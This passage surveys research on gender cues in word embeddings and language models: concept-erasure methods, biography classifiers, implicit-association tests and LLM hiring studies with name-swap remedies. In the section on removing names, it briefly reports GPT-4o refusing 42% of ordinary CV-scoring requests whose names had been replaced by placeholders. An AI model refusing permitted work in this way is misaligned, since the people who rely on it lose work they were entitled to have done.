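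LEACE did almost no damage to the vectors but left nearly all the gender information available to a neural network. The non-linear methods reduced the network's accuracy to near chance, but they damaged the vectors. The best combination discarded more than half of the dimensions. The similarity scores are rough because they come from only 196 word pairs. KRaM, for example, scored 0.58 here but 0.48 in its original publication. The difference between LEACE and the non-linear methods is still fairly consistent.

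Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that no practical method can protect against every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, gender could be effectively encrypted in the vectors, and a method would have to decrypt it to remove it selectively.

Work from 2026 has reduced the loss in profession accuracy without refuting the conjecture. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that the best earlier methods left gender in the biographies recoverable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, lowered this to roughly chance by repeatedly adjusting the vectors to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence on gender. The loss in profession accuracy varied with the language model that produced the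 vectors. It was only slight with DeepSeek vectors and profession labels to guide the process, so the heavier losses with BERT may be due more to BERT than to the link between gender and work.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a vector and the other rebuilds it. The second network also receives the gender label, so the compressed vector doesn't need to contain gender, and training penalizes any gender information that remains there. If the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed vector is independent of gender, no classifier of any kind can recover gender from it, and it keeps all the other information in the original vector. Training may not meet either condition.

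On BERT biographies, with gender prediction down to about 56%, profession accuracy was about 74% with this method, compared with 56% for Obliviator without profession labels and 61% with them. Both 2026 papers tested vectors for whole texts, such as biographies and tweets, so their results do not show how well the methods would remove gender from the vectors of individual names.

### The labels still come from a list

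INLP replaced ten definitional pairs with 22,500 labelled words, but every label came from a single pair, "he" and "she". R-LACE and kernelised erasure used the male and female labels from the same data. Saillenfest and Lemberger took their labels from the main direction of several word pairs, as in the 2016 method.

A word can therefore get the wrong label if its gender doesn't show on the chosen line. For example, "surgeon" could have had the opposite label if the line had been woman–man instead of she–he. A woman's name that is also a place, such as "victoria", might fall near the middle and count as neutral. The classifier would then learn that whatever marks the name as female is unrelated to gender.

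Random mistakes do little harm. Suppose the male and female groups are equally large and a share $\varepsilon$ of each has the wrong label, with average vectors $m$ and $f$. The difference between the labelled groups is then

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)m + \varepsilon f\big] - \big[(1-\varepsilon)f + \varepsilon m\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)(m-f)$$

The difference is shorter but points the same way, so LEACE would remove the same direction whether 10% of the labels were wrong or none were. Systematic mistakes are more serious. If the he–she line misses most names from one language or ethnic group, the learned direction will miss most of what marks gender in those names.

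The tests have the same problem, because their labels come from the same line. Linear accuracy of 49.3% means that a classifier cannot recover a word's original he–she lean, but a name's lean is not the same as the sex of the people who have that name. Population records, such as the Social Security counts, would provide name labels that do not depend on the embedding.

### When a name's gender is worth keeping

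Choosing between "he" and "she" for Mary requires predicting Mary's gender. If no classifier can predict gender from Mary's vector, a program that has only that vector must guess the pronoun. After linear erasure, which is less drastic, a neural network could still recover Mary's gender, but a program with a linear final step could not.

INLP also changes pronouns, since it exempts no words. Before INLP, the nearest neighbours of "himself" were "him", "herself" and "his". Afterwards they were "herself", "oneself" and "he". This change would harm a program that has to work out whether "himself" refers to John or Mary, but not one that sorts CVs by profession.

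A system can sometimes avoid the conflict by erasing gender only from the vectors it uses to make a decision. In the biographies experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues placed the projection between BERT and the profession classifier. BERT still processed every name and pronoun in the text, and only the classifier received vectors without linear gender information. Another part of the system could use the original vectors to interpret pronouns.

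Simai and colleagues acknowledge that no method can erase gender completely and preserve everything else when some of the information to be kept is itself correlated with gender. For example, knowing that someone is a nurse makes it more likely that the person is a woman, so a vector that identifies nurses perfectly cannot be completely independent of gender.

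## Names as gender cues in classifiers and language models

A language model such as BERT or GPT-4 starts from a table of vectors, much like a word embedding, with one entry for each word or piece of a word. It then revises the vectors layer by layer, using the surrounding text. BERT uses the words on both sides, while GPT models use only the words that come before. In both, "Jordan" gets one vector in "her husband Jordan" and another in "his wife Jordan". In "Mary is a doctor", the vector for "doctor" can pick up gender from "Mary" even if the table's entry for "doctor" is neutral. Neutralising the table, as hard debiasing does, therefore can't keep gender out of the vectors the model finally uses.

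Lists of gendered terms miss most names, and even a long list of American names doesn't cover Japanese ones such as Haruto or Honoka. In Japanese, the last sound and last written character of a name together are a very strong sign of gender, and Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used this to choose the names for their experiment in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. A model that has learned such patterns could guess the gender of a name that is on no list, perhaps even one it has never seen.

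Other words add weaker cues. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, had GPT-2 complete the sentence "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by" with "him" or "her". The model assigned "her" 53% of the probability. Replacing "the chef" with "someone" raised this to 65%, although none of the remaining words is gendered by definition.

A model can infer from the name that Mary is probably a woman. It can use that inference properly, for example to work out that "she" in "Mary told John she was leaving" means Mary. The inference can also affect a decision that shouldn't depend on gender, such as whether to interview Mary. Inferring gender from a name can produce errors, as with an Italian man called Andrea, but it is not unfair in itself. A remedy that prevents all such inference also prevents its proper uses.

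### Biographies without names or pronouns

The early evidence on decisions comes from classifiers much simpler than today's language models. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected the online biographies later used to test concept erasure, and trained three classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the first sentence. One used only which words were present, another used the average of their word vectors, and the third was a neural network that read the words in order. The researchers trained each classifier twice, first on the full text and then without the person's first name and eleven words: he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, Mr, Mrs and Ms.

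With the full text, the word-presence classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the classifier identified correctly, so a recruiter who used it to find surgeons would make an existing imbalance worse.

Deleting the names and pronouns narrowed such gaps and hardly changed overall accuracy. But large gaps remained in some occupations, and they still tended to follow the balance of men and women in each occupation. For the word-presence classifier, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

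To find out how much gender information was left, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from the cleaned biographies. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so a classifier could not succeed just by learning that most nurses are women. Accuracy was 65.5% using word presence and 68.2% with the neural network, compared with 50% for guessing. The network consistently relied most on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female".

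An ordinary list of gendered terms would include all five of those words, so part of the problem was the short deletion list. But a longer list could remove information about a person's work, since "women" may appear in a biography because the person specialises in women's health. It would also miss the many words that are only slightly more common in biographies of one sex. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the vocabulary correlated with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

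De-Arteaga and colleagues also gave the network trained on cleaned biographies some text that still contained "she". It had never seen the word in training, yet it gave "she" much more weight than the network trained on full text did. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which let a network treat an unfamiliar word like similar words it has learned to use. First names would presumably have the same effect. If so, developers must remove names from the text the finished system reads as well as from its training data.

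### Training with name vectors

*What's in a Name?*, by many of the same researchers, makes use of the gender information in name vectors instead of trying to remove it. Employers often have no gender labels, or may not legally use them, but they do have names. The method therefore penalises a classifier during training if its confidence varies with people's names. For each occupation $c$, it computes

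$$\ell_c = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-\bar p)(n-\bar n)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to a person's true occupation, $n$ is the average of the vectors for the person's first and last names, and $\bar p$ and $\bar n$ are their averages over everyone in that occupation. Training minimises the usual error plus a multiple of the average length of $\ell_c$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that name vectors have a single entry, which is 1 for John and Paul and −1 for Amy and Lisa. All four are surgeons, and the classifier gives "surgeon" probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The average probability is 0.6. Multiplying each person's difference from that average by their name entry gives 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so $\ell_c$, the average of these products, is 0.15. It would be zero if the classifier gave the men and the women the same average probability.

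The finished classifier doesn't need anyone's name, so a woman called Alex can benefit even though her name is a weak clue to her gender. However, the method wouldn't work with name vectors that had all their gender information removed.

On a standard dataset for predicting income, the method reduced the gap between men and women in correct predictions from 0.299 to 0.163, while average accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 79.0%. But this dataset has no names, so the researchers assigned each person one that matched the recorded sex and race. The classifier also received sex as an input, which gave the method an obvious source of bias to correct.

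On the real biographies, the same version of the method lowered the gap only from 0.173 to 0.168. Deleting names and pronouns lowered it to 0.111, and also adding the penalty lowered it to 0.108 at best. The researchers suspect that the classifier, which had a separate weight for each of more than 11,000 words, fitted the training biographies too closely for the improvement to carry over to new ones.

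### Models that reject stereotypes

Developers now train chat models to avoid prejudiced answers, and the models usually reject stereotypes when asked about them directly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested whether stereotyped associations remain. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with blunt statements, such as the claim that women are bad managers. On a standard set of questions that give too little information to answer, it correctly pointed this out 98% of the time.

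Bai and colleagues' own, less direct test gives a model a list of words such as "office" and "wedding" and asks it to write either "Ben" or "Julia" after each. The score is the share of office words paired with Ben plus the share of wedding words paired with Julia, minus 1. If Ben gets six of seven office words and Julia three of seven wedding words, the score is 6/7 + 3/7 − 1, or 0.29. A score of 1 means that the model paired every word with the stereotypical name. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, they found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 topics, which covered race, religion and health as well as gender.

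In another test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign Ben the management workshop. Its answers were less biased when it was asked about one person at a time.

The word test gives the model no obvious basis for choosing except the names, so it reveals an association but not whether the model would treat Julia worse when it had relevant facts about her. Bai and colleagues found that the associations predicted decisions, with a one-point higher score multiplying the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, so pairing Ben with "office" could have influenced its next answer. The researchers also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word test.

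They compared the word test with WEAT scores computed from context-dependent vectors. Because GPT-4's own vectors are not public, they used two of OpenAI's embedding models. The two measures had a correlation of 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 when they combined the prompts for each stereotype. The word test's answers predicted decisions better than the vectors did.

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test with and without this step. These are the scores for men's and women's names with career and family words:

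| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.995 | 0.028 |
| GPT-4.1, then o3 | 0.989 | 0.225 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.813 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.508 | 0.465 |

The Claude result is the clearest because it compares one model with itself, while GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. The changes for Gemini and Llama were not significant. Llama has no reasoning setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step. But they told it in the same prompt to write only the answers, so it may hardly have reasoned at all.

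A model with a score near zero may still be using gender. In another test, which paired names with words for power and weakness, reasoning moved Claude's score from 0.703 to −0.247, so its answers leaned against the stereotype. Apsel and Jones found no such reduction for associations unrelated to social groups. They suggest that reasoning brings in the values that developers trained into the model, but they can't tell whether it reduces bias in general or only on this kind of test.

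### Hiring tests

In a hiring test, researchers give the model the same CV under different names, so any consistent difference in its answers comes from the name.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) compared two ways of signalling a candidate's gender. One set of candidates had the 25 most popular men's or women's names. The other had 25 gender-neutral names, each followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". Using 120 real CVs, the researchers asked models in separate prompts to rate each candidate's qualifications, decide whether to hire them and set their pay. They tested GPT-4 only on the pronoun version. The paper came out in April 2026 but was based on a 2024 thesis, and its models, which ranged from LLaMA 2 to GPT-4, were already old by then.

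Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, and they generally rated women as better qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money. Mistral had the largest pay gap, at 11 cents on the dollar in one field, but the gap was under 3 cents with all industries combined.

Pronouns tended to have more effect than names. With pronouns, the difference in qualification ratings was larger, and two models showed pay differences about twice as large. This may be because a name is a less certain sign of gender, or because pronouns in brackets draw attention to gender. A filter that removed only pronouns would leave part of the effect, and one that replaced only names might leave most of it.

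*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 13 models on 6,007 real US job postings. Each model gave a yes or no for each candidate in 48,048 matched pairs of men and women. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had a yes rate 1.92 percentage points higher for men. Ten of the twelve later models had higher yes rates for women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant difference.

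Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models is from before 2024. They also list gender as part of each candidate's profile. If the models received this information explicitly, the differences do not come from names alone.

Hoffstedde and colleagues ran a similar test in Japanese. They converted 60 CVs to the standard Japanese format and presented each under 12 men's and 12 women's names, for two jobs. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Women's names raised the score by 0.16 points on average. The effect was significant for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but not for Llama 3.3 70B.

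Three of these studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. It strongly associated men's names with careers, but treated men and women equally in the American hiring test and gave women higher scores in the Japanese one. The two hiring results may be compatible, since a small difference in score need not change a yes-or-no decision. Neither shows the preference for men that the word test would suggest. A model can evidently associate men with careers and still rate women's CVs higher, so making "engineer" equally close to John and Mary would not necessarily make its hiring decisions fair.

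One proposed explanation for the preference for women is that training against discrimination has overcorrected. This is plausible, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Hoffstedde and colleagues test it. The newest models in these tests date from spring 2026, so the results may not hold for the leading models at the end of that year. Most of the tests also use few names, though a larger set is available from *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which compares résumé screening across 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

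### Forced choices between two names

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse reported 300,000 choices between pairs of first names. They gave small models a sentence with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked which of two names fitted better. The names came from the 500 most popular for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half of the comparisons paired names of different genders from the same decade, and the rest paired names of the same gender from different decades.

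The models favoured women's names overall, but the order of the names mattered more. The paper's tables list inconsistent versions of some models, so this table includes only the three models whose versions match throughout. The last column gives the factor by which the odds of choosing the first name rose when a man's name moved into second place.

| Model | Odds of choosing the first name | Effect of moving a man's name to second place |
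|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 22 to 1 | × 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11 to 1 | × 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 to 1 | × 2.2 |

Bhetwal and colleagues randomised the order of the names, so order does not explain the preference for women's names. But if someone used such a model to choose between two candidates, being listed first would help a candidate more than gender would. The preference also depended on the sentence. A sentence about a fight with a spouse, for example, drew more women's names than average. As the researchers acknowledge, the task measures associations more than harm, since the model is given only a name for each person.

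### Removing or replacing the name

The most direct remedy is to take the name out before the model processes the text. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a privacy filter to replace every candidate's name with a placeholder, which removed nearly all of the difference between men and women.

The design almost guaranteed that result, because the men's and women's versions of each CV differed only in the name. Without it, the model received the same text twice. Real CVs differ in other ways, and the biographies study shows that a classifier can use those differences. The standard Japanese CV also includes a photograph.

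With the placeholder, GPT-4o also refused to answer 42% of the time, apparently because the filtered text triggered its safety filter. Giving every candidate the same ordinary name might avoid this, but Hoffstedde and colleagues did not try it. The results of Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that using a gender-neutral name would help only if the pronouns were removed too.

Removing names suits decisions that don't depend on who is who. It works less well for a reference letter that mentions several people, because a single placeholder would make John and Mary indistinguishable. Numbered placeholders would keep them apart but would not show which of them "she" refers to.

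### Averaging over swapped names

Another option is to keep a name in the text but run the model several times with different ones. If $s(x,n)$ is the score for CV $x$ under name $n$, the final score is

$$\bar s(x) = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} s(x,n)$$

where $N$ is a fixed set of men's and women's names. A CV that scores 7.0 as John's and 7.4 as Mary's gets 7.2, whoever sent it. The applicant's real name cannot affect the result, because every applicant gets the same set of names. Unlike swapping names in training text, this doesn't require retraining the model.

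The pronouns have to change with the names, and everything else stays the same. If the CV mentions a women's rugby team, every copy will mention it too, and the model can still respond to that. The copy that puts John on the women's team may also get an odd score because it is inconsistent. If the model compares two candidates directly, the average should also cover both orders of the candidates, because order strongly affected the choices between names.

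The hiring studies used swapped names to measure bias and did not test averaging as a remedy. The biographies study gives a rough idea of how many decisions averaging might affect. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and swapped the pronouns and titles, the predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of people, depending on the classifier. The main drawback is computing time, since using the 24 names from the Japanese test would take 24 runs for each CV.

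### Telling the model to ignore gender

Hoffstedde and colleagues tried the easiest remedy, which is to instruct the models not to be biased. They told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. They found no meaningful reduction in bias overall. The table gives effect sizes for four of the models, where a positive number means higher scores for women.

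| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore name and gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.383 | 0.287 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.310 | 0.242 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.153 | 0.081 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.125 |

The effect became somewhat smaller for three models and larger for Llama, where it became significant. The name remained in the prompt, so the models could still use it.

Gerszberg and colleagues tried two other prompts. In one, they asked the model to evaluate candidates fairly and uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. In the other, they asked it to give reasons. Neither prompt reduced bias consistently. Asking for reasons also made models less likely to hire anyone, by 15% with gendered names and 26% with pronouns. The comparisons of bias are rough because they measured bias by p-values, which depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference.

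A model's built-in reasoning, which is different from asking it to give reasons, greatly reduced the stereotyped associations in Claude. Gao and colleagues switched reasoning off for the GPT-5 models they tested, so their results do not show whether it would change hiring decisions.

### Changing the model's internal vectors

Concept erasure could instead remove gender from the vectors inside a language model. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that use GPT or Claude through an online service don't have. None of the hiring studies tested concept erasure.

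Erasure is also harder to confine to one decision in a chat model than in the biographies experiment, because a chat model uses the same layers to interpret "she" and to score the candidate. Erasing gender in early layers could cause errors about who did what, but if it is erased only in late layers, gender can still affect the assessment in earlier ones. If the method erases only the gender information that a linear classifier can detect, later layers may still recover the rest, because they are not linear.

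Erasing gender information completely would at least work against a preference in either direction, since a model that can't detect gender can't favour men or women. Weakening only the stereotyped associations would be less useful for the later models in the hiring tests, most of which favoured women.
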